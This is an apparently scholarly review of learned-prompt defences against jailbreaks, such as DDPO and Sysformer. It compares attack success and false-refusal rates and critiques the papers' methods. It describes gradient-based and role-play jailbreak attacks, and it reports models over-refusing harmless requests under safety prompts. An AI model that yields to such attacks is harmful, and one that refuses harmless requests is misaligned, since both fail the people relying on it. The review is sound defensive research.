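Both text-based defences train a prompt based on how it affects the model's answers. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) first asked why written safety prompts work. The prompt might help the model recognise harmful requests, or the model might already recognise them and the prompt might only make refusal more likely.

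To test this, they used GPT-3.5 to write 100 pairs of questions, each with one harmful and one harmless question that share a verb. In one pair, the harmful question asks how to construct a false narrative to deceive others, and the harmless one asks how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. The two sets of questions also had nearly the same average length, so harmful questions were hard to identify by length or wording. The researchers then gave the questions to eight chat models of about seven billion parameters, without a safety prompt and with each of three written ones.

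For each question, the researchers took the last token's hidden state after the final layer and plotted it along the two directions in which the states varied most. In all eight models, harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even without a safety prompt, and a straight line could separate most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses, but did not noticeably improve the separation.

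The models' answers changed accordingly. The table shows the effect of Llama-2's official safety prompt. Zheng and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each question and counted the question if any response was a harmful answer or a false refusal.

| Model | Harmful answered, no prompt | Harmful answered, with prompt | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
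| Llama-2-chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| CodeLlama-instruct | 4% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Orca-2 | 54% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Mistral-instruct-v0.2 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 58% | 3% | 0% | 1% |

Refusals of harmless questions rose in every model, but the counting rule overstates the increase a typical user would notice. For Llama-2, the 21% corresponds to 112 refusals among 2,000 responses, or 5.6%.

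The models that answered harmful questions most often still separated them from harmless ones in their hidden states, so their weakness was not simply a failure to recognise harm. This is encouraging for any defence that relies on a weakly aligned model's hidden states. But Zheng and colleagues deliberately used clear-cut questions, and discarded pairs if GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question.

Jailbreaks are a harder case because, as Gao and colleagues found, they move hidden states in the middle layers closer to those of harmless requests. A boundary fitted only to plain requests could therefore misclassify a jailbreak as harmless. SafeIntervention's classifier could still identify jailbreaks, but its training examples included some.

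### Moving the two kinds of request apart

Directed Representation Optimization starts from a written safety prompt and adjusts its token vectors so that the model's hidden states move towards refusal for harmful requests and away from it for harmless ones. To find the refusal direction, Zheng and colleagues reduce each final hidden state to its position along four main directions, then fit a formula that predicts from this position how likely the model is to refuse. The refusal direction is the one in which this predicted likelihood rises fastest.

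For each request, they compare the value of f under the learned prompt with its value under the original:

Δ = f(learned prompt) − f(original prompt)

loss for a harmful request = −log σ(Δ)

loss for a harmless request = −log(1 − σ(Δ))

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the learned prompt moves a request two units towards refusal, the loss is about 0.13 for a harmful request and 2.13 for a harmless one. Training adjusts the prompt's vectors to reduce the total loss over the 200 questions.

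The objective has two more terms. One applies the same comparison to a predictor of harmfulness, and removing it made little difference. The other penalises changes to the rest of the hidden state. Removing that term lowered the models' average win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests answers to ordinary instructions, from 63.5% to 52.6%.

Because this loss uses hidden states, the training needs no example answers. Zheng and colleagues compared this method with ordinary prompt tuning, which trains the same kind of vectors on the models' own good and bad responses. They averaged the results over the eight models and took the harmful requests from two benchmarks not used in training.

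| Prompt | Harmful answered, MaliciousInstruct | Harmful answered, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 49.4% |
| Written safety prompt | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| Directed Representation Optimization | 1.6% | 1.4% |

Refusals of new harmless questions also fell, from 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0% with the learned one. Zheng and colleagues also tested every model against GCG suffixes optimised on Llama-2. Harmful answers fell from 13.3% to 3.1%, with the weakest result, 12%, on Mistral-instruct-v0.1. The suffixes were not optimised against the defence, so the test did not cover an attacker who knows the prompt.

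The learned vectors stayed close to their initial values. When Zheng and colleagues replaced each vector with the nearest real token, they recovered the original safety prompt almost word for word. A developer who inspected the prompt this way would see no sign that it now affected the model differently.

Later comparisons disagree on whether Directed Representation Optimization or Prompt Adversarial Tuning is the better defence. Mo and colleagues measured an average attack success rate on Vicuna-7B of 10.0% for Directed Representation Optimization and 1.8% for their own method, Prompt Adversarial Tuning. In the tests by Obidov and colleagues, Directed Representation Optimization did better on all five models.

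### Must a fixed prompt trade missed attacks for false refusals?

Obidov and colleagues argue that a fixed prompt can't adapt to the request, so it fails on weakly aligned models and on harmless requests that look harmful. The strict form of the argument is that a prompt strong enough to stop disguised attacks must also make the model refuse those harmless requests, while a weaker prompt lets attacks through.

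This would follow if the prompt pushed every request towards refusal by the same amount. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above zero. A disguised attack scores −1, and the student's request about a "bombed" test scores −0.5. Any fixed increase large enough to make the model refuse the attack would also make it refuse the student.

But a fixed prompt can affect different requests differently, because attention and the later layers combine the prompt with the request. Suppose the hidden states also contain a harmfulness value h, which is 1 for the attack and −1 for the student, and the prompt adds 2h to each score. The attack's score rises to 1 and the student's falls to −2.5, so the model refuses only the attack.

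In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two effects of defences. A "safety shift" raises refusal for all requests, while "harmfulness discrimination" widens the gap in refusal between harmful and harmless ones. They studied 28 defences, mainly on LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. Written safety reminders mostly produced a safety shift. On one benchmark, adding examples of safe behaviour to the 13-billion-parameter model's prompt raised refusals of harmful requests from 30% to 52% and lowered answers to harmless ones from 96% to 92%.

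Defences that rewrote or analysed each request were better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which gives some support to input-dependent methods, but the practical gains were small. On the same benchmark, having the smaller 7-billion-parameter model analyse the user's intention raised refusals of harmful requests from 14% to 20% and answers to harmless ones from 97% to 99%.

Learned fixed prompts have had mixed results. Mo and colleagues found that lowering α made their prefix stop more attacks but reduced the model's MMLU score. Sharma and colleagues trained a fixed set of vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat to compare with their input-dependent method. On the StrongReject benchmark, the fixed vectors cut refusals of harmless requests from 67% to 7%, but also cut refusals of harmful ones from 99% to 40%. On JailbreakBench, the model still refused every harmful request, and refusals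 of harmless ones fell from 70% to 57%, a difference of only four of the 30 harmless test requests.

Directed Representation Optimization is the clearest counterexample, since it reduced both kinds of error relative to the written prompt. Some of the errors it removed had been introduced by the written prompt itself. Llama-2 refused 1% of the new harmless questions with no prompt, 19% with the written prompt and 5% with the learned one. The questions were also unambiguous, so the result does not cover the hard cases that Obidov and colleagues have in mind.

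Their own tests contradict the strict argument that a fixed prompt can lower attack success only by also lowering the benign pass rate. Compared with no defence, the fixed prompt from Directed Representation Optimization lowered attack success and raised the benign pass rate on three of their five models. On Deepseek-7B, attack success fell from 59.5% to 40.1% while the benign pass rate rose from 91.5% to 95.4%, but the remaining attack success was still far too high for an adequate defence.

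Fine-tuning can cause over-refusal, as fixed prompts can. When Long and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller LLaVA model on a dataset that emphasises refusals, it refused every harmful request in one test but answered only 9% of the harmless ones. After they added 5,000 ordinary instructions to the training data, it answered 43% of the harmless requests and still refused 97% of the harmful ones. Because the choice of training examples can matter this much, a fair comparison between fixed and input-dependent prompts requires training both on the same data.

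## How a defensive prompt is generated from the request

To set up DDPO, a developer first chooses the layer after which the vector enters the sequence (the injection layer), then trains the generator that computes the vector from each request.

### Choosing the layer

Obidov and colleagues start from the hypothesis that some layers distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than others. To find the best layer, they run a set of each through the undefended model and record the last token's hidden state after every layer. They compare these states by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors:

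cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| × |v|)

score of a layer = average of cos(u, v) over all pairs

In each pair, u comes from a harmful request and v from a harmless one. The layer with the lowest score becomes the injection layer.

In every model they plotted, the score was high in the early layers, fell to a minimum 62% to 81% of the way through the model, and then rose again. In a 32-layer model such as Llama-3-8B, that is roughly layers 20 to 26. They attribute this pattern to early layers processing surface features, later ones representing the user's intent, and the last few preparing the response.

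DDPO's generator reads a hidden state after the injection layer, and the vector it produces enters the next layer, so reading and injection happen at the same depth. The paper's introduction describes the generator's input as coming from the model's "early layers", which could wrongly suggest that DDPO reads the request near the start of the model.

*COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding a model's refusal direction, had already used almost the same criterion. It keeps the 10% of layers with the lowest similarity between harmful and harmless prompts and searches those layers for the direction. DDPO keeps only the lowest-scoring layer.

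### What the layer score measures

A low similarity between two groups is not the same as a clear boundary between them. If each state is first divided by its own length, the average over all pairs reduces to a single product of two averages:

score = (average of u/|u|) · (average of v/|v|)

The score therefore depends only on the average direction of each group. It falls when requests vary widely within a group, because their directions partly cancel, even if the two groups overlap completely. A large component shared by all the states keeps the score high even when the groups never overlap.

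A two-dimensional example shows how badly the score can mislead. Each layer below lists the states for four requests in order: a harmful and a harmless one about chemistry, then a harmful and a harmless one about finance.

| | Harmful states | Harmless states | Average similarity | Best possible classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (10, 1), (11, 1) | (10, −1), (11, −1) | 0.98 | 100% correct |
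| Layer B | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.50 | 50% correct |

In layer A, the first number is large in every state, so the angles are small. But the second number is positive for both harmful requests and negative for both harmless ones, so a classifier can use its sign to separate them without error. DDPO's rule would select layer B, where the states depend only on the topic and no classifier can do better than chance.

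Subtracting the average of all four states from each state before computing the angles removes the common component. The score is then −0.8 in layer A and 0 in layer B, so the rule picks the useful layer.

Real layers are unlikely to be this extreme, but the shape of the measured curves doesn't rule out the problem. If every prompt ends with the same chat marker, all requests start with an identical vector at that position, and their similarity is exactly 1. This similarity falls as attention brings in information from the rest of the request, whether that information concerns harm or just the topic. Two random sets of harmless prompts would therefore show some of the same decline. Comparing them would help show how much of the decline has to do with harm, but Obidov and colleagues report no such control.

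High similarity can be just as hard to interpret. *COSMIC* reports unusually high values for Gemma-2-27B-IT and suggests that they could make a good refusal direction extremely difficult to extract, but Layer A also has high similarity and separates the groups perfectly.

A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier on each layer and measure its accuracy on new prompts. When Wu and colleagues did this for SafeInt, accuracy exceeded 95% from about the tenth layer onwards. If many layers separate the requests this well, separability alone is not enough to choose one, and the number of later layers the vector can influence may matter more. Liu and colleagues chose the layer for Late Prompt Tuning by comparing task accuracy at different depths. Obidov and colleagues report no results for DDPO at any other layer, so their curves show where similarity is lowest but don't establish that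 the defence works best there.

Even a dip that does relate to harm could mean either that the model represents the content as harmful at that depth or that it is already moving towards a refusal. The difference matters because, after a jailbreak, a model may still represent the request as harmful without moving towards a refusal. *HARC* (2026), which studies these two signals, finds that the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B peaks around layer 12 and drops in layers 20 to 28. In a 32-layer model, DDPO chooses from a range within those later layers, so it may select a layer where the two directions are less similar.

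This could help DDPO if its generator learns to use the harmfulness signal, which training on jailbreaks paired with refusals encourages. But a developer cannot tell from the layer score which signal produced the dip. Obidov and colleagues don't say whether the harmful prompts used to choose the layer included jailbreaks. A layer that separates plain harmful requests well might do worse on disguised ones.

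### From the request to the vector

Once the developer has chosen a layer and trained the generator, DDPO handles each request in five steps:

1. It adds a placeholder, a vector of zeros, after the request's tokens. An attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that controls which positions the model can attend to, hides the placeholder.
2. The model runs the request through its layers up to and including the injection layer.
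3. The generator takes the hidden state of the request's last token and computes a vector from it.
4. This vector replaces the placeholder, and the mask now makes it visible.
5. The remaining layers process the extended sequence, and the model writes its answer.

If h₁ to hₙ are the hidden states of the request's n tokens after the injection layer, and e is the generated vector, the fourth step changes the sequence from

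[h₁, …, hₙ, placeholder] to [h₁, …, hₙ, e]

The placeholder reserves a position number, which the model uses to track token order, for the vector. The mask affects only the answer's tokens, which come after the placeholder, because the request's tokens come before it and cannot attend to later tokens. The answer's tokens also pass through the early layers, where the placeholder presumably has to stay hidden from them, since it contains nothing useful until the injection layer.

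The generator itself is a standard two-layer network:

e = W₂ · GELU(W₁hₙ + b₁) + b₂

In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the matrix W₁ reduces the last token's state to 512 numbers, and W₂ expands the result back to 4,096. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

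GELU lets each of the 512 units work as a switch. Suppose one unit's input is 3 for a harmful request and −3 for a harmless one. GELU turns these into about 3.00 and −0.004, so the unit adds about three times its column of W₂ to the vector after a harmful request and almost nothing after a harmless one. If adding that column makes refusal more likely, this single unit could in principle provide the whole defence. Training might also produce a more complicated mapping, in which the vector depends on the topic or the type of attack.

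A plot of DDPO's generated vectors could help distinguish these possibilities, but Obidov and colleagues don't include one. Two tight groups would suggest a simple switch. Liu and colleagues made such a plot for Late Prompt Tuning, using 1,000 sentences, and found that sentences with similar hidden states received similar prompts.

In *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), learned prompts placed after the text did much worse than prompts placed before it on a small version of GPT-3. The suggested reason is that a prompt after the text has to work at many positions, because its position depends on the text's length. DDPO's vector also comes after the input, so its position varies too. The problem is probably less serious for DDPO, because the five models in its tests encode the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, and the vector always sits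 directly before the answer.

Adding more vectors did not consistently improve DDPO, and Li and Liang had earlier seen a similar result. When they placed trainable vectors between the input and the output, their score fell from 67.9 with one vector to 66.7 with 20.

### Training the generator

The loss has the same form as in ordinary safety training. The target is a set refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill this request", for harmful prompts and a helpful answer for harmless ones:

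L = c₁ · L(harmful) + c₂ · L(harmless)

Both terms are cross-entropy losses. For a target with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

−[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …]

where every probability also depends on the request and the generated vector. If the model gives the refusal's first token a probability of 0.05, that token contributes 3.00 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it contributes only 0.11. Once an answer has begun with "I cannot", a chat model usually finds the rest of the refusal likely without help. Most of the training signal for harmful requests therefore probably comes from the first few tokens.

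During training, gradients pass back through the frozen upper layers and the vector to the generator, and only the generator's weights change. DDPO's loss depends only on the answer, so the generator can learn to produce any vector that leads to the right tokens. Directed Representation Optimization instead trains its prompt to move hidden states in a chosen direction.

The paper omits several details that could affect the result, including the weights c₁ and c₂, the learning rate, the number of harmless training examples, and the source of the helpful answers. If those answers came from the undefended model, the second term would mainly train the generator to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Answers from another source could also change the model's style or improve its responses, which would make the defence look less disruptive than it is.

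### Size and running cost

For a hidden width of 4,096, the two matrices contain 2 × 512 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 parameters. The offsets add 512 + 4,096 = 4,608, for a total of about 4.2 million. This is about 0.05% of an eight-billion-parameter model, and at two bytes per parameter the generator takes up 8.4 megabytes. Vicuna-13B has a hidden width of 5,120, so its generator needs about 5.2 million parameters.

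The generator is a small network, but it has about 84,000 trainable parameters for each of the 50 jailbreak prompts in its training set, more than enough to memorise them. Good performance on those prompts would therefore be weak evidence of how well the defence handles new ones.

The generator takes about 4.2 million multiplications and runs only once per request, because the model reuses the vector for the whole answer. An eight-billion-parameter model needs roughly eight billion multiplications for every token it processes, so almost all the extra work comes from the added position, which takes about as much computation as one more token. For a 100-token request and a 200-token answer, this increases computation by around 0.3%. The text prompts in Prompt Adversarial Tuning and Robust Prompt Optimization add 15 and 20 tokens, respectively.

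Obidov and colleagues considered having a separate language model, such as GPT-2, write a new prompt for each request. They rejected this because two models would have to process every request, and a helper model small enough to add little computation might misunderstand difficult requests. They describe DDPO's overhead as minimal but report no timings. The estimate above supports their claim about computation, but it excludes the engineering work of modifying software that normally runs all the layers without interruption.

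Training also takes less memory when the prompt is injected at a deeper layer, because the training signal passes through fewer layers. In Late Prompt Tuning, moving the prompt from layer 13 to layer 19 of a 24-layer model increased the memory saving over full fine-tuning from 56.6% to 71.5%, but lowered accuracy on the test task from 69.5% to 62.6%. Layer 19 is 79% of the way through that model, close to the deepest point in DDPO's range.

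### How the vector can affect the first token

The order of the sequence has a consequence that Obidov and colleagues don't discuss. Let F stand for the layers after injection, which compute each position's final state from that position and the ones before it. The last request token and the added vector then have these final states:

z(request) = F(h₁, …, hₙ)

z(vector) = F(h₁, …, hₙ, e)

An undefended model predicts the first token of its answer from z(request), which doesn't depend on e. If the defended model did the same, the vector could affect only the second token onwards. For the vector to affect the first token too, the model must predict that token from z(vector).

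The published description of DDPO implies, but does not state, that the model predicts the first token of its response from the vector's position. Standard generation software predicts the next token from the last position in the sequence, which in DDPO holds the vector. The low attack success rates also suggest this arrangement. The refusals used in training begin with "I". If the vector had no control over the first token, a weakly aligned model would often open with "Sure" instead, and the vector would have to turn the answer into a refusal after an opening that never appeared in training.

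Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also suggest that the vector can affect the first token of the answer. Testers often score MMLU by this token, which is the letter of the chosen option. With this scoring, a vector that couldn't affect the first token would leave the score unchanged, but DDPO changed it slightly on all five models, for example from 65.5% to 63.5% on Llama-3. This evidence is only suggestive, because the paper doesn't explain how the test was scored.

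The conclusion remains an inference, and it could change if the vector comes before the markers that chat systems usually add after the user's text to open the model's turn. The model would then predict the first token of its response from the last marker, and the vector would influence that token only through attention. The published sequence puts the vector at the very end, but the training algorithm treats its position as a setting.

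If the model does predict from the vector's position, the attention formula for an added position describes DDPO's effect on every token except the first. For that one, the vector has a more direct route to the output. In Llama-style models, each layer adds its result to the hidden state it receives, which gives

z(vector) = e + everything the later layers add

The generator can therefore use e to raise the score of a particular token directly. Suppose "Sure" has a score of 5, "I" has a score of 2, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model starts its response with "Sure" 95% of the time. If e raises the score of "I" by 6, the model starts with "I" 95% of the time instead. In a real model the effect is less exact, because e also changes the outputs of later layers and the model rescales the final state before it computes the scores.

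This route doesn't depend on λ, the share of attention that later tokens give to the vector. A long request reduces λ but doesn't weaken the vector's direct contribution to the first token. DDPO might therefore be able to start a refusal even when the request is so long that the vector has little effect on the rest of the answer. The model would then have to continue the refusal largely by itself, and chat models usually do continue a refusal once they have started it.

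Direct control also makes harmless requests harder to handle, because the model has to start a helpful answer from a generated vector instead of the last token's state. The generator can pass on some of that state, but its 512 units cannot carry all 4,096 numbers. The model can recover more of it by attending to the request in the remaining layers (six to 12 in a 32-layer model). MMLU scores change little, which suggests that the model usually recovers enough.

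A developer could check whether the defence affects the first token by comparing that token's probabilities with and without the vector. If they are identical, the defence acts only from the second token onwards.

### Is DDPO the first defence of its kind?

Obidov and colleagues claim that DDPO is the first jailbreak defence to use deep prompt optimisation, which places learned prompts inside the model instead of at its input. They also claim it is the first defence based on prompt optimisation to generate its vectors dynamically.

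Late Prompt Tuning used nearly the same generator design in 2022 to classify text. In the version that reads a single hidden state, the formula differs from DDPO's only in using ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, instead of the smoother GELU.

| | Late Prompt Tuning | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Classifying text | Refusing harmful requests |
| Generator reads | State of one token that represents the whole input | State of the request's last token |
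| Hidden units | 128 | 512 |
| Vectors generated | 5 | 1 |
| Injection layer | Middle layer, chosen by task accuracy | Layer with the lowest similarity score |

DDPO and Late Prompt Tuning also share a rationale. Liu and colleagues criticised earlier input-dependent prompts for needing an extra encoder to read the input, which slowed training and use, so Late Prompt Tuning reuses the model's own hidden states, as DDPO does. Obidov and colleagues describe the model's own understanding of language as "an advantage that other deep prompt optimization methods ignore", but Late Prompt Tuning uses it too. They cite *P-Tuning v2*, whose prompts are fixed, but not Late Prompt Tuning.

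This omission doesn't refute the novelty claim, which covers only jailbreak defences. The three fixed-prompt defences from 2024 all work at the input layer. SafeIntervention made input-dependent changes inside a model in 2025, but it edits existing hidden states rather than adding a prompt. The claim is plausible if "prompt" means an added position, though the application is more novel than the mechanism.

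The second claim is harder to defend. In June 2025, Sharma and colleagues introduced Sysformer, which computes defensive vectors from each request and supplies them to a frozen model at its input layer. Obidov and colleagues published DDPO in March 2026 without citing Sysformer. The two groups may have worked independently at around the same time, but Sysformer appeared first.

One could argue that Sysformer rewrites the vectors of an existing system prompt, whereas DDPO inserts a new prompt. On that reading, the claim still holds, but it no longer covers the general idea of adapting a learned defence to each request. A more accurate claim would be that DDPO was the first to apply a generator like Late Prompt Tuning's to jailbreak defence.

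## Tests of input-dependent prompts against fixed ones

A defence that computes a new vector for every request is more complicated than one that reuses a single vector, so it should perform better under the same conditions. Obidov and colleagues compared the two approaches for DDPO, and Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison for Sysformer.

### How the DDPO experiment worked

Obidov and colleagues used five chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Deepseek-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Openchat-3.5. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench and tested nine types of prompt. One type was the plain request, and two were PAIR attacks and human-written jailbreaks. The other six were GCG and five attacks that also use gradients to choose tokens:

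- GCG-M optimises one GCG suffix for many requests and models.
- AutoPrompt considers replacements at one position at a time.
- UAT looks for a short sequence that works with any input.
- GBDA optimises a probability for each possible token.
- PEZ optimises continuous vectors and rounds them to the nearest real tokens.

The attacks in the training set were 50 examples of GCG and human-written jailbreaks. The tests used 230 new prompts for each of nine attack types, or 2,070 in total. Seven of the nine types were not in the training set, although five of those seven search for tokens in much the same way as GCG.

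To measure false refusals, they used 500 harmless but suspicious-looking requests from JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak, a large collection of adversarial prompts.

With this design, a generator could score well by recognising the format of a jailbreak instead of the harm in the request. The results on plain harmful requests partly rule this out, since those requests have no jailbreak format and DDPO let through at most 2.6% of them on any model. Adding GCG suffixes or role-play scenarios to harmless requests would test this more directly. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests with adversarial framing, but Obidov and colleagues don't say whether they used any.

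### A fixed vector at the same layer

To isolate the effect of input dependence, one experiment replaced the generator with a single trainable vector that was the same for every request. This vector entered the model at the same layer as the generator's output and was trained on the same data.

| Model | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, generated | Benign pass rate, fixed | Benign pass rate, generated |
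|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 12.32% | 0.77% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Deepseek | 22.90% | 0.39% | 86.8% | 94.6% |
| Vicuna | 47.20% | 0.68% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Llama-2 | 9.52% | 1.40% | 70.0% | 93.2% |
| Openchat | 79.32% | 0.97% | 99.0% | 95.6% |

Depending on the model, 8 to 29 of 2,070 attacks succeeded against the generated vectors, and 197 to 1,642 against the fixed vector. Chance variation between prompts can't explain gaps this large.

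The fixed vector did worse than no defence on three of the five models. Without a defence, their attack success rates were 6.77% (Llama-3), 35.39% (Vicuna) and 71.20% (Openchat). The fixed vector also raised their benign pass rates by 3 to 5 points, so it seems to have made them more willing to answer both harmful and benign requests. It had the opposite effect on Deepseek and almost no effect on Llama-2.

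The balance between harmless and harmful training examples may explain part of this. A single vector has to serve both terms of DDPO's loss. If the harmless examples outnumber the harmful ones or have more weight, the best compromise may be a vector that makes the model more compliant. More weight on the harmful examples would probably have produced a stricter vector. Obidov and colleagues report only one setting, so the table doesn't show the best trade-off a fixed vector could achieve.

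### A possible handicap for the fixed vector

The vector's position may also have disadvantaged the fixed version, because the model probably predicts the first token of its answer from that position instead of from the last token of the request.

A vector generated from the request already carries some information about it when inserted, whereas a fixed vector can gain that information only through attention in the remaining layers.

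The process could remove some of the model's own tendency to refuse. This would explain why the fixed vector made three models more compliant, though nobody has tested this. A fixed prefix avoids the problem because it leaves the last request token at the end of the sequence.

A developer could test this by inserting both kinds of vector just before the last request token. If the fixed vector then performed much better, the published comparison would have overstated the benefit of input dependence. A developer could also give each request a vector that the generator computed for a different request. If DDPO works by adapting to the request, swapping vectors between harmful and harmless requests should make it fail.

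### Is one vector a fair stand-in for fixed prompts?

Fixed soft prompts usually contain many vectors, often spread over several layers, but the fixed version of DDPO has only 4,096 trainable parameters in most of the models. The generator has about 4.2 million. The experiment therefore changes both the number of trainable parameters and whether the vector depends on the request.

Obidov and colleagues varied only the number of generated vectors. Averaged over the five models, the attack success rate was 0.84% with one vector, 1.29% with five and 0.70% with ten, and the benign pass rate stayed between 95% and 96%. One generated vector already stopped nearly all attacks, while the fixed vector left plenty of room for improvement.

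*Late Prompt Tuning* controls better for size, though it tests text classification instead of jailbreak defence. Liu and colleagues also tested fixed prompts in every layer (P-Tuning v2) and smaller training sets. The table compares the average scores from these tests with those of the fixed and generated middle-layer prompts.

| Prompt | Numbers trained | Full training set | 500 examples | 100 examples |
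|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one layer | 21,000 | 87.9 | 78.9 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, every layer | 985,000 | 89.0 | 79.3 | 71.3 |
| Generated, one layer | 792,000 | 90.1 | 85.2 | 81.5 |

The generated prompt beat the every-layer prompt despite having fewer trainable parameters, and its lead grew from 1 point to 10 as the training data shrank. With 100 examples, the every-layer prompt did worse than the fixed prompt placed in only one layer. Adding more fixed vectors might therefore not have helped much with only 50 jailbreak examples. These results support input dependence, but the gaps are modest compared with those in the DDPO experiment, where the fixed vector sometimes failed completely.

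A larger fixed prompt trained on more data can work as a safety measure. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) trained 100 fixed vectors at the input layer on 10,000 prompts. They wanted to protect models small enough for a phone the way a guard model would, without having to run a second model to check each response.

For each training prompt, the original model generates a response and the guard model estimates the probability that it is safe. With the soft prompt present, training makes the same response likely if it looks safe, or a stock refusal likely if it looks unsafe. Training needs no human labels because the guard model's estimates determine which prompts should lead to a refusal.

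On Llama-3-3B, the share of safe responses to the "Do Anything Now" role-play jailbreak rose from 37% to 77%. The share of harmless prompts refused also rose, from 27.25% to 36.1%, but adding the guard model itself gave almost the same figure, 35.9%. A version with the same number of vectors but a different measure of distance between the two systems' outputs refused 84.6% of harmless prompts, so the training objective can matter a great deal.

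Alfarra and colleagues also varied the number of vectors from 10 to 200, and safety improved on both benchmarks as the number rose. A test with one fixed vector therefore probably understates what fixed prompts can do. Alfarra and colleagues didn't test a generated prompt, but they suggest adapting soft prompts to the input as future work. The missing experiment would compare DDPO with fixed prompts of different sizes, using the same training data and a range of loss weights.

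### Gaps in the DDPO comparison

Obidov and colleagues state that the fixed vector and DDPO had identical training data, but they don't say whether the three published defences did too. They write that "the defenses were evaluated in a zero-shot setting for seven of the attacks", which suggests that all of them may have been trained on the same 50 jailbreaks. If the published defences were instead trained on their original data, the comparison also reflects differences in training data.

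The number of harmless training examples is missing. This matters most for the fixed vector, because training it on too many harmless examples could explain why it made three models more compliant.

The results for undefended models also seem to come from a different set of prompts. With 230 prompts, every success rate must be a multiple of 1/230, or about 0.43%. The rates for the defended models are, but most of the undefended ones aren't. For PEZ, AutoPrompt, GBDA and GCG-M, the undefended rates on all five models match whole numbers of successes out of 448. For example, the 51.12% for PEZ on Deepseek is 229 out of 448. The undefended benign pass rates have a similar problem, since 94.45% of 500 requests is 472.25.

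If the two sets differ in difficulty, a comparison with the undefended model mixes the effect of the defence with that of the prompts. This may have happened on Openchat, where GBDA succeeded 55% of the time without a defence but 65 to 72% of the time against each of the three published defences. All three defences may have made the model more vulnerable, but harder test prompts would produce the same pattern.

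The finding that the fixed vector was worse than no defence on three models is therefore less certain than it looks. The comparison between fixed and generated vectors doesn't have this problem, because all ten attack success rates correspond to whole numbers of successful attacks out of 2,070. However, Obidov and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much results vary from one trained vector or generator to another.

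### Sysformer

Sysformer adapts the system prompt to each request. Sharma and colleagues start from a short written prompt that tells the model to be helpful, honest and safe, and look up the embedding of each of its tokens. A small transformer then changes these embeddings in two rounds, each with two steps:

1. Self-attention lets the positions in the system prompt exchange information.
2. Cross-attention lets each of those positions draw information from the embeddings of the user's request.

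The result has the same number of vectors as the original system prompt and replaces it in front of the unchanged request. The frozen model then processes the whole sequence as usual.

Unlike DDPO's vector, Sysformer's vectors come before the request and can change how the model processes it. But Sysformer has less information about the request, because it reads only the embeddings of individual tokens instead of a hidden state from deep inside the model. Its published formulas include no information about word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same system prompt. Sharma and colleagues also tried embeddings from two models designed to represent whole sentences, but these gave no overall improvement.

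The training loss combines four terms:

L = w₁ · L(refusal) + w₂ · L(compliance) + w₃ · L(classification) + w₄ · L(reconstruction)

The refusal and compliance terms play the same roles as the two terms in DDPO's loss. For harmless requests, the target is either the model's own answer or a template that begins "Sure here is". The classification term helps a simple classifier separate harmful and harmless requests in the model's final hidden states. The reconstruction term keeps the new system prompt close to the original to preserve the deployer's instructions.

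One fixed baseline trains the system prompt's embeddings directly with the same losses. It has the same number of vectors in the same position as Sysformer, which avoids the main objection to DDPO's single-vector comparison, but Sysformer still has many more trainable parameters. A second baseline trains a fixed suffix of five vectors, placed after the request at the input layer. The table shows the refusal gap on JailbreakBench, in percentage points.

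| Model | Written system prompt | Fixed embeddings | Fixed suffix | Sysformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 27 | 33 | 50 | 77 |
| Llama-2-7B | 30 | 43 | 57 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 93 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7 | 13 | 50 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 70 | 73 | 60 | 90 |

Sysformer had the largest gap on every model. Sharma and colleagues use the fixed embeddings as their main comparison and report the suffix only in an appendix, but the suffix did better on three of the five models. Sysformer's lead over the better fixed prompt for each model ranges from 17 to 27 points. On Phi-3.5-mini, it leads the fixed embeddings by 57 points and the suffix by 20.

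The suffix results are also relevant to the possible handicap of DDPO's fixed vector, because both the suffix and the vector come after the request. On Llama-3.1, the suffix cut refusals of harmless requests from 30% to 0%, but also cut refusals of harmful ones from 100% to 60%. Llama-2 and Mistral also complied more often with both kinds of request. This fits the idea that a fixed vector at the end of the sequence can weaken a model's own tendency to refuse, but the balance of the training loss could have the same effect.

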